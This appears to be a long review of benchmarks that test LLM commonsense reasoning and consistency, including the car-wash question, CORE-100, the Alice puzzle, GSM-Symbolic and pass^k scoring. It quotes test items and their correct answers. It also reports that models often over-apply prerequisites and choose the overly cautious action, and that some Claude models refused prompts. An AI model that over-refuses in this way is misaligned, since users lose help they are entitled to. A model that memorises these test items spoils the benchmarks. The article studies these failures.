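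| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Coffee: first favours driving at | Car wash: first favours driving at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
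| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Six of the seven models favoured walking to a nearby car wash. They switched to driving at a shorter distance than they did for coffee, but only at 200 metres or more. In every model, the car wash and coffee curves had similar shapes, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97, and the car wash curve was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1. Li and colleagues conclude that the prerequisite shifts the decision towards driving but does not determine it. They found the same pattern for filling up at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre. They call the shift "roughly constant", which overstates its consistency in some models. For Qwen3-8B, it was 8.8 at 10 metres and 4.9 on average.

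GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but this doesn't show that it understood the prerequisite. The prerequisite lowered its scores by an average of 2.5, almost the same as the 2.4 for Qwen3.5-27B, which got the question wrong. GPT-OSS-120B hardly favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it favour driving. The researchers also point out that its car wash curve still slopes downwards, whereas a decisive prerequisite would make it flat. The slope is weaker evidence, because a person who knows the car must come along could also be surer about driving 50 kilometres than 50 metres.

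In other scenarios the shift was usually large enough to produce the correct choice. Five of six models chose correctly at every price when a cheaper business could not provide the service the customer needed, and four of six chose correctly at every distance when the question was how to get a heavy purchase home.

This method captures only a model's immediate answer, because the model cannot write out its reasoning first. GPT-OSS-20B even favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which it would be unlikely to recommend in a normal reply.

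### The 500-prompt test

For the broad set, the Heuristic Override Benchmark or HOB, Li and colleagues let models answer freely. The salient cue in each scenario is a short distance, a quick method, a low price or a business whose name sounds suitable. The unstated prerequisite is one of five kinds:

- **Presence:** an object has to be at the destination, as at the car wash.
- **Capability:** the chosen means must be able to do the job, which rules out carrying a sofa home on foot.
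- **Validity:** the plan must not break a basic condition, as driving on a flat tyre would.
- **Scope:** the business must offer the service, and a petrol station may not repair tyres.
- **Procedure:** the customer must have completed an earlier step or arrive at the right time, for example before the shop closes.

The set has 142 basic questions in which a prerequisite applies, 141 rewrites without the prerequisite, and 217 further variants and controls. The researchers gave each prompt to 14 models ten times each and used a model to grade the answers.

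The models averaged 84.2% on the basic questions. They averaged 61.5% on presence, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% on the other four kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on presence with 91.1%, while GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.0% and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%.

Individual models' results here don't match their results in the distance study. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that favoured driving to the car wash there, scored 31.7% on presence questions here. Qwen3.5-27B, which had favoured walking in every wording of the car wash question, scored 78.3%. The scenarios differ, and in HOB the models could write before answering. A model's first inclination evidently doesn't reliably predict its final advice.

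Accuracy also rose as the cue got weaker. On 19 scenarios that came in three strengths, it was 70.0% with a strong cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. Part of this rise is not evidence of better reasoning about prerequisites, because in the weak version of the car wash question the car wash is about two miles away, and many people would drive that far for any errand.

Average accuracy fell to 73.9% on the rewrites without the prerequisite, which suggests that some correct answers to the basic questions came from a general preference for caution. But the rewrites changed more than the prerequisite. The two versions differed in length by an average of ten words, and only four of the 100 pairs the researchers checked were close enough in wording to count as minimal pairs.

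### CORE-100 and how people checked it

CORE-100 addresses this problem with 100 scenarios. In one, changing a couch to a lamp removes the difficulty of carrying it home. Each scenario also has two longer versions in which the prerequisite still applies. One adds a clause that states the prerequisite, such as that the couch is far too heavy to carry, and the other adds an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as that the couch has a light grey cover. Comparing these two versions shows whether a model benefits from the information or just from the extra words.

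Claude drafted the scenarios, and Li and colleagues paid 22 trained annotators to check 141 candidates. Five raters judged each version, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the better action in each version and the ratings for confidence and naturalness were adequate. Two other people compared the versions side by side to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers fixed each batch of questions before any model saw it, so they could not select questions based on how models answered.

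This process removed several plausible-looking questions. Raters were unsure about one that assumed a jewellery shop could not replace a watch battery, because many do. Another assumed that household bleach cannot be used in a swimming pool, which is debatable. Based on the scenario identifiers, even the main car wash scenario from HOB appears to have failed the check after a rewrite.

Ten models then chose between two options, A and B, seven times for each version. A program could read the choice directly, so the test didn't need a judge.

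| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
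| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models over-applied prerequisites more often than they missed them, so ordinary accuracy overstated how well each one performed. The gap between ordinary and balanced accuracy ranged from 4 points for DeepSeek R1 to 11 for GPT-5.4, and all ten gaps stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Claude Opus 4.6's usual choice was right in both versions of 81 scenarios, and its only kind of error was choosing the cautious action in both versions of the other 19.

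Pairing the questions also changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on ordinary accuracy but fourth on balanced accuracy, while DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second and GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth. These exact places are uncertain because there were only 100 scenarios. The 95% interval for selectivity is 0.74 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.78 to 0.90 for DeepSeek R1, so the two could easily swap places. The evidence that every model leans towards caution is much stronger than the evidence for their order.

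Misses were concentrated in presence questions, as in HOB. Averaged over the models, p_A was 0.73 for presence questions and at least 0.92 for every other kind. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time. GPT-5.4's answers to presence questions were correct 47% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout's 28%. Over-application was about equally common for all five kinds of question, with p_R between 0.19 and 0.28.

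Li and colleagues' claim that frontier models "have not solved the car-wash problem" needs qualifying, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every presence question correctly on every try when the prerequisite applied. But when they answered HOB's presence questions freely, they scored 80.6% and 91.1%.

Stating the prerequisite helped the models that tended to miss it. Compared with the irrelevant clause, it raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, but by no more than 7 for any other model. The irrelevant clause alone had almost no effect.

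### Prompts that make models more cautious

A prompt can raise ordinary accuracy just by pushing a model towards the cautious action. Jo and a follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), scored their prompts only on the car wash question, so their results don't show whether the same prompts would also lead a model to recommend driving to buy a gift card.

Li and colleagues tried three prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios. They instructed the model to think step by step in one, to list the conditions that the goal requires in another, and to break the goal into steps or resources in the third. Across four models, only one of the twelve comparisons showed a gain in selectivity that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. Six of the twelve estimated changes in selectivity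 were negative.

One reason is that most of these models had little room to improve on questions where the prerequisite applied. Their main error was over-applying it, and a prompt about conditions can make that worse. When GPT-5.4 listed conditions first, its p_A rose by 0.004 and its p_R by 0.049. A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the main resource or place was unavailable. The researchers kept this prompt separate because it hinted at the comparison they were testing. With it, DeepSeek R1 over-applied prerequisites far more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, while its ordinary accuracy barely changed.

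The answer format may also have limited the prompts' effect. Models had to give their choice on the first line, so a model not using a reasoning mode would have had to choose before writing any list. The study could easily have missed small gains, since many of the margins of error were at least four points in either direction.

The prompt to list conditions had looked more successful on HOB. With it, the share of the 500 questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten tries rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's share rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. Llama 4 Scout's total was misleading, because its score on the basic questions fell from 66.9% to 57.0% and the improvement came from questions without the prerequisite. But GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds, from 71.8% to 82.4% with the prerequisite and from 58.9% to 70.9% without it, which a general push towards caution can't explain. HOB and CORE-100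 differ in wording, answer format and scoring, and Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement to any one of these.

### A judge that knows too much

Testers often give a model judge notes on what a question is meant to test, and with paired questions they may be tempted to reuse the same notes for both versions. To test the effect of this reuse, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers that a program had already scored based on the letter chosen.

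In one condition, the judge's notes included the prerequisite, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle. The judge agreed with the program on all 360 answers to versions where the prerequisite applied, but on only 25 of the 120 answers to versions where it did not. Of those 120 answers, 96 were correct, and the judge marked 95 of those 96 wrong. When the judge was given only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it agreed with the program on all 480 answers.

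Giving a judge the correct explanation helps only if the explanation fits the version it is grading. A tester who used the same notes for both versions would conclude that models over-apply prerequisites almost all the time, when much of the error was the judge's. HOB's own judge, Qwen3-32B, had notes indicating when the prerequisite had been removed. Even so, two people who regraded a sample agreed with it on only 87% and 75% of answers to these rewrites, compared with 89% to 97% of other answers. HOB's figure of 73.9% for the rewrites is therefore less certain than its figures for the basic questions.

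### What CORE-100 leaves open

The human score of 0.867 comes from the same ratings used to select the scenarios, so it is not an ordinary human baseline. To be kept, a scenario needed at least four of five raters to agree on the right action in each version. This meant p_A was at least 0.8 and p_R at most 0.2, which guaranteed a selectivity of at least 0.6. A new group of people would probably score lower, and the claim that nine of the ten models are less selective than people depends on how much lower.

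The forced choice between two options makes scoring reliable but is unlike ordinary advice. A free-form reply can recommend walking and mention that driving makes sense if the customer has other errands. It can also start with the wrong recommendation and then correct it. The scores don't measure how often a user would end up with a plan that fails.

Each kind of prerequisite has only 16 to 24 scenarios. Presence has 16, so a single scenario accounts for about six points of a model's score for presence. The comparison between kinds was also exploratory, as the researchers had not committed to it in advance. HOB shows the same weakness, which makes the result for presence more convincing, although the two sets share a scheme and some material.

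Raters found the versions without the prerequisite less natural, at 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for the versions with it. Odd wording may cause some of the over-application, though people chose the right action in about 90% of their ratings of the same texts. All the scenarios are in English.

The researchers collected the answers in July 2026. The ten models don't include the Claude Fable and GPT-6 models that led SimpleBench in September, so CORE-100 can't show whether those models still lean towards caution.

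### The Alice puzzle

Researchers can also change a question's details without changing the reasoning it requires. A model that can solve a puzzle with one set of numbers should also be able to solve it with another set that is just as easy. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) introduced a family puzzle for this purpose, and *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to more puzzles and newer models.

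In the puzzle, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. His sisters are Alice and her M sisters, so the answer is M + 1, regardless of the number of brothers. With four sisters and one brother, the answer is five. Song and colleagues quote a typical wrong answer from a model, "4", based on the brother having the same number of sisters as Alice. The output also includes a claim that the logic was double-checked.

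Nezhurina and colleagues used four versions and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt:

| Brothers | Sisters | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had one brother and four sisters. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other models scored close to zero. A model that averages 50% may be reliable on some versions and almost always wrong on others.

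To find the cause, the researchers kept the family the same but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed the original puzzle did well on all three questions, and the swings mostly disappeared. The last question is the most informative because its answer is M + 1, the same as in the original puzzle. The models could count Alice among the girls, but they did not reliably count her among her brother's sisters.

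The four versions also differ in word order, with two mentioning the brothers first and two the sisters. GPT-4 does best on a version that starts with brothers and worst on one that starts with sisters, so word order may account for some of the difference. Either way the model is unreliable, since neither change should matter to someone who understands the family.

Publishing the puzzle also meant that later models could be trained on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, answered nearly all the original versions correctly but did badly on a new puzzle: Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, and Bob has six brothers. How many brothers does Alice have? (The answer is seven, because Bob is one of them.) Nezhurina and colleagues suspected contamination. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle, it also scored high on that puzzle and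 low on the new one. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't prove that it did.

Reasoning models did better, but their scores still varied. On a similar puzzle about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%. One smaller model, trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning, scored 94% on a test of difficult school mathematics and 0.3% on the friends puzzle. On a harder puzzle about two circles of colleagues, o3-mini scored over 90% on one version and under 10% on another that differed only in one number.

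The study includes no models from 2026, and its newest OpenAI model is o3-mini, released in January 2025. The results show that models at that time could score well on hard mathematics and still fail a simple family puzzle. They are not evidence about the models of late 2026. The puzzle has also been public for so long that a good score on the original version would now mean little.

### GSM-Symbolic

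The best-known test of this type is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, and used templates to make 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, and the researchers took this as evidence that language models do not really reason. In a separate variant, they added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't, which cut accuracy by up to 65%.

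Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models to re-examine the effect of new names and numbers. After allowing for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and the change was no longer significant for four of the eight once the researchers accounted for this. Failing to multiply large numbers is an arithmetic problem, which is different from failing to understand the question. The study did not test the variant with the irrelevant clause, and all its models have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

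Newer models lose little accuracy on the original GSM-Symbolic. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) report drops of 1.3 points for GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, 2.2 for o3 and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Irrelevant material also seems less of a problem than it was. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems and found that distracting context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o mini, the weakest model it names, and not in o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

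The drops were larger when Singh and colleagues also rewrote the story around the numbers but kept the calculation the same, for example by turning a plague into a spreading rumour. GPT-5 then lost 7.6 points, o3 8.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.7. Some of this loss comes from how they chose the questions. They tested the rewritten problems on three older models and discarded many that all three got right or all three got wrong, which left a larger share of problems that at least one model had failed.

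## Asking the same question many times

Testers repeat a question unchanged to measure how often people who ask it get a correct answer, whereas they use paired and rewritten questions to test whether the answer depends on the right facts. A single trial can't measure how often the answer is correct, because the software picks each token partly by chance. A model that gives the right advice seven times in ten will probably pass one trial, and a tester who stopped there would record that it gets the question right.

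Ten trials are better but still leave a lot of doubt. A model that is right 80% of the time has about a one in nine chance of getting ten out of ten. By the usual 5% standard, ten correct answers in a row are compatible with any true success rate above about 74%, and ten wrong answers with any rate below about 26%. Each trial also has to be a new conversation, because earlier answers in the same chat are part of the model's input, so later answers depend on them.

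### Pass@k and pass^k

Researchers summarise repeated trials with three measures:

- **pass@1** is the probability that a single answer is correct, which is ordinary accuracy.
- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct.
- **pass^k** is the probability that all k answers are correct.

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k answers are correct (pass^k) is p^k. At a success rate of 97%, pass@4 is above 99.999%, but pass^4 is about 88.5% and pass^16 is about 61.4%. The same model can therefore look almost perfect or rather unreliable, depending on the measure.

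*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, traces pass@k to a 2021 evaluation of models that write code and pass^k to a 2024 benchmark for assistants that use software tools. Pass@k makes sense for code because a programmer can run several candidate programs and keep the one that works. Someone who asks for everyday advice usually gets one answer and has no similar way to test it. Pass^k is more relevant to a service that has to answer many customers correctly, or to an agent that has to get every step of a task right. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, a 23-step task fails more than half the time.

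The formula p^k holds for a single question, but not always for the average over a benchmark. Suppose a model averages 97% on 100 questions. If its success rate is 97% on each question, its pass^4 is 88.5%. If it always gets the same 97 right and the other three wrong, its pass^4 is 97%. Asking again usually corrects a mistake in the first case but never does in the second.

Testers estimate both measures from a limited number of tries. If c of n answers are correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then:

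pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers, and five of those ways leave out the wrong answer. The estimate of pass^4, the chance that four tries are all correct, is therefore 5/15, or one third.

BrainBench's figures for answers right in every run are a form of pass^k, while SimpleBench averages its five runs and so reports pass@1.

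### The car wash question, ten times each

In February 2026, Wunderlich reported the results of putting the car wash question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. He ran the test through Opper, a company whose service connects software to many developers' models. Each model received the question without other instructions and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first run, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times, collecting another 530 answers.

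| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 | GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 Flash, Sonar Pro |
| 1 or 2 | 7 | Including DeepSeek v3.2 and both GPT-OSS models |
| 0 | 33 | Including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all Llama and Mistral models |

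Only five of the 11 models that passed the first run answered correctly in all ten later runs. Sonar, from the search company Perplexity, passed the first run but none of the later ten. GLM-4.7 failed the first run and then passed six of the later ten.

In the first run, 11 of the 53 models answered correctly (21%), close to the 20% rate in the later tries (106 of 530). One trial per model is enough to estimate how a large group performs, but not to identify which models are reliable.

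Thirty-three models gave no correct answers in the later runs, and Wunderlich writes that the right answer "isn't accessible to them". However, one of the 33, Sonar, had answered correctly on the first run.

Some correct choices came with bad reasons. Sonar and Sonar Pro produced the correct choice, driving, with the argument that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. In the later runs Sonar produced the same argument but ended with "walk". The Claude Opus 4.1 answers that Opper published repeatedly mentioned that the owner would have to drive the car there to wash it, but wrongly recommended walking for a first trip to pay or look around.

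### How people answered

Opper also had Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich says people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but his own counts give 46, since seven models were right at least eight times in ten. GPT-5 was right seven times in ten, which is too close to the human figure to rank it above or below people.

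With 10,000 respondents, the margin of sampling error is less than one percentage point, but carelessness is a bigger problem. Wunderlich describes the respondents as having "two buttons and no time to think", and reports no check to remove people who pressed one without reading the question. Random pressing is unlikely to explain the whole result, because 57% of respondents would have had to press at random while everyone else chose "drive". It is more likely that many people glanced at the short distance and chose "walk", as the models did. The trained raters who checked CORE-100, by contrast, rarely missed a prerequisite.

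The poll also doesn't measure consistency, because each person answered only once. Its 71.5% result could mean either that 71.5% of people always get the question right or that everyone gets it right 71.5% of the time.

### Objections to the test

The question doesn't specify where the car is. Some of the people who chose "walk" may have assumed that it was already at the car wash, but nobody recorded their reasons. That assumption doesn't account for the models' answers, because the reasons in those answers were mostly about fuel, exercise and the short distance.

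The result also doesn't depend on one exact wording. In *The Carwash Test*, a Substack newsletter post, chorrocks describes asking nine AI systems a similar question, over twenty runs, about a dirty car and a car wash 100 feet away. Roughly half the systems failed.

A forced choice prevents a model from asking where the car is or qualifying its answer. This may change how often models fail, but models make the same mistake in ordinary chats. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a chatbot that recommended walking because starting and parking the car would take longer.

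Wunderlich used each developer's default settings, which may have put some models at a disadvantage. The reasoning version of Grok-4-1 was right eight times in ten, while the non-reasoning version was never right, so some of the other models with no correct answers might have done better in a reasoning mode.

Opper also has a commercial interest in the result, because the post recommends the company's own tools for supplying models with context. It has published the individual answers, so anyone can check the counts. More seriously, the test has only one question. It is good evidence that early-2026 models varied from one try to the next on this question, but it can't show how reliable they were at commonsense reasoning in general.

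The post has no results for the Claude Fable, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. A perfect score from them would mean less than it did in February, because the question and its explanation have since spread widely enough to appear in training data. New questions would better test whether late-2026 models are consistent.

### How Google DeepMind chose its questions

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, consists of such questions. Its name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. The First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and each family tests one skill in slightly different ways. In one family, each prompt shows coloured lettering and asks for the colours of certain letters.

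Kelly and colleagues started with widely shared examples of elementary mistakes and used a pilot set of 500 prompts to divide them into 23 skills. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, each of which had to test one skill, be easy to explain and need no special knowledge. Each also needed "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The five were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For each seed they wrote four variants by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing a picture's layout. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. This left 315 families of five prompts.

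Four people then answered each seed using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 families for faults such as ambiguity, a wrong answer key or a variant that changed the task. Almost half of the families that people had found easy were unusable, which suggests that similar faults are common in benchmarks without such an audit. Finally, the researchers removed one variant from each family.

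### Four correct answers or sixteen

Kelly and colleagues call their strictest score "family pass^4". The 4 is the number of tries at each prompt, and each family has four prompts, so the score is the probability that all sixteen answers are correct.

The researchers ran each prompt six times per model and estimated pass^4 from those six answers. The estimate is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four, and 0 for three or fewer. A family's score is the product of the estimates for its four prompts, so a model that answers correctly on 23 of a family's 24 tries scores 33%.

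The researchers tested 18 models this way, without search or other tools. Selected results follow. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages. One is based on the assumption that errors are spread randomly across all tries, and the other only on the assumption that failures on one prompt are unrelated to failures on the others in its family.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | Family score (16 of 16) | If all tries were independent | If only prompts were independent |
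|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% | 84% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% | 59% |
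| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% | 8% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on the family score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (±4.3 points). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 54.2%, so newer models do much better. It was not one of the seven models the researchers used when writing the prompts.

Part of the gap between companies comes from refusals, which counted as failures and occurred only in Claude models. Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% if its refusals and the few answers that the length limit cut off had counted as correct.

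### Where errors cluster

Among the top 12 models, doing badly on one prompt was only weak evidence that a model would do badly on a similar one. Their family scores were only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than they would have been if failures on the four prompts in a family were unrelated. A model that lacked a skill altogether would tend to fail all four prompts, so its errors would cluster in a few families and its family score would be well above that baseline. But when one of these models failed at least one try in a family, all its failures in that family were on a single prompt in 61% to 85% of cases.

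Errors cluster much more strongly within a single prompt. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been scattered at random over all tries, its family score would have been about 70%. Its pass@4 was 97.9%, almost the same as its pass^4 of 97.5%, so it hardly ever gave both right and wrong answers to the same prompt. It failed about 2% of the prompts nearly every time, and asking again would rarely have helped. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a pass@4 of 83.6% and a pass^4 of 52.6%, so four tries at one prompt gave mixed results 31% of the time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model failed in all six tries, and half from prompts that it failed only some of the time.

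Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the underlying capability. They base this on the top models giving at least one correct answer in 99.3% to 100% of families. This test is very easy to pass, because it requires only one correct answer in sixteen. A model that always solves three of the prompts and never solves the fourth would pass. The prompts that GPT-6.2 Astra failed nearly every time are better evidence of what it could not do, at least in that form.

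Different models also tended to fail the same prompts. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. There were 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that variant, compared with 11 on the other three prompts combined. The models may share a weakness there, or the prompt may have a fault that the audit missed. People had answered only the seed prompts, so there are no human results on the variant to help decide between these explanations.

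### Comparing the models with people

People answered the final seeds correctly 90.8% of the time, and 12 of the 18 models had a higher pass@1 over all the prompts. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only seeds that at least three of four people had solved. But people worked without a calculator, and the reviewer attributed all their mistakes on these seeds to slips rather than unclear questions.

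Nobody measured how often people would give sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. If their errors were independent, people with a 90.8% success rate would do so only about 21% of the time. The exam therefore doesn't show that models are less consistent than people, although a business that relies on a model may still need it to be more consistent than a person.

Models also tended to be less accurate on the types of question that people answered more accurately, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types. For example, models almost always got logical deduction right, although people did worst on it, and models did poorly at counting objects in pictures, which people found easy.

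### How much of the exam is common sense

Kelly and colleagues label only four of the 136 families as commonsense and physical reasoning, which covers "basic physics, gravity, and object permanence". Another three cover what a speaker means in practice, and two cover cause and effect. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon tied for first place with 88.9% on a larger group of 18 reasoning and language families. A model would get the same score by failing two of the 18 families outright. The uncertainty ranges from 72% to 100%, so these results can't be used to rank the leading models on common sense.

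Most of the exam tests whether a model can read a picture correctly. Of the 136 families, 79 include images, and visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers, most often misjudging a position, direction or path, or miscounting objects. In another 8%, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one given, or accepted a false premise. Similar reliance on stereotyped defaults and false premises causes commonsense failures elsewhere. Claude Fable 5.2 labelled the causes, and Gemini 4 Carbon, labelling the same failures, agreed 84% of the time.

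More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. On the four commonsense families, the 18 models gained an average of 13.8 points, though with so few families the true gain could be quite different.

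The scores also don't estimate how often models fail at simple questions in ordinary use, because every seed had already made some model fail. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so nobody wrote the prompts to make those 16 fail. But answers from the evaluated models influenced the audit and the choice of which variant to drop. Newer models may also share weaknesses with the older ones, and questions that the older models always got right are missing. To estimate the rate of failure in ordinary use, developers need a sample of real conversations.

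### A contest for new failures

To limit contamination, Google DeepMind has published only 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private. Alongside the exam, it opened a public contest for everyday questions that current models still get wrong (Kelly, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's blog). The contest runs until 15 December 2026 on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and the prize is $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The winning entries may shape later versions of the exam. They could add the everyday planning questions that it mostly lacks, but like the existing questions, they will have been chosen because a model failed them.

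## Whether models lack the knowledge or fail to use it

A model that gets the car wash question wrong may never have learned that a car has to be at the car wash, or it may have learned this and not applied it. The wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell which. The difference matters to developers because a model that lacks the knowledge needs more training data, while one that already has it might only need a better prompt or more time to reason.

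### Four explanations and what they predict

A model that lacks the knowledge should also fail a direct question, such as whether a car wash can clean a car that is parked at home. If the model has the knowledge but a salient cue outweighs it, the model should answer the direct question correctly and make more mistakes as the cue gets stronger.

A model might also detect the problem and comply anyway, perhaps because raters rewarded helpful-looking answers during training. Its answers would then mention the problem but still give a useless plan. Or it might misinterpret the question. If it treats a request for a delivery schedule as a school arithmetic problem, it should do better when the wording makes clear that somebody will act on the answer.

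More than one explanation can be true of the same model, and some evidence fits several. Telling a model that the car must be at the car wash usually improves the answer, but because this both supplies the fact and draws attention to it, the improvement doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or failed to use it. An answer that points out that sand runs out of a funnel, then calculates the number of trips with the outlet blocked, could reflect mere compliance or a fair reading of the request.

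### How SaliTrap works

Wu and colleagues built SaliTrap, which appeared in July 2026, to distinguish models that miss a problem from models that notice it and proceed. Each of its 1,145 questions asks for help with something impossible and contains about six numbers that invite calculation. The questions come in four kinds:

| Kind | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | Carrying 300 kg of sand in an open funnel |
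| Environmental mismatch | 164 | Navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field |
| Temporal or physiological violation | 301 | Studying the day after tomorrow to raise a past exam score |
| Rule mismatch | 485 | Paying a supermarket with amusement park tokens |

Language models did most of the work of producing the questions:

1. Experts wrote a few prototypes, and a model expanded them in small batches, with instructions to cover tools and settings that were still missing. Filters removed near-duplicates.
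2. Three model-based checkers read each candidate. One confirmed that the task was still impossible, another that nobody could answer without dealing with the impossibility, and the last rated how natural the question sounded.
3. A "solver" model attempted the task, and a model judge labelled its answer.
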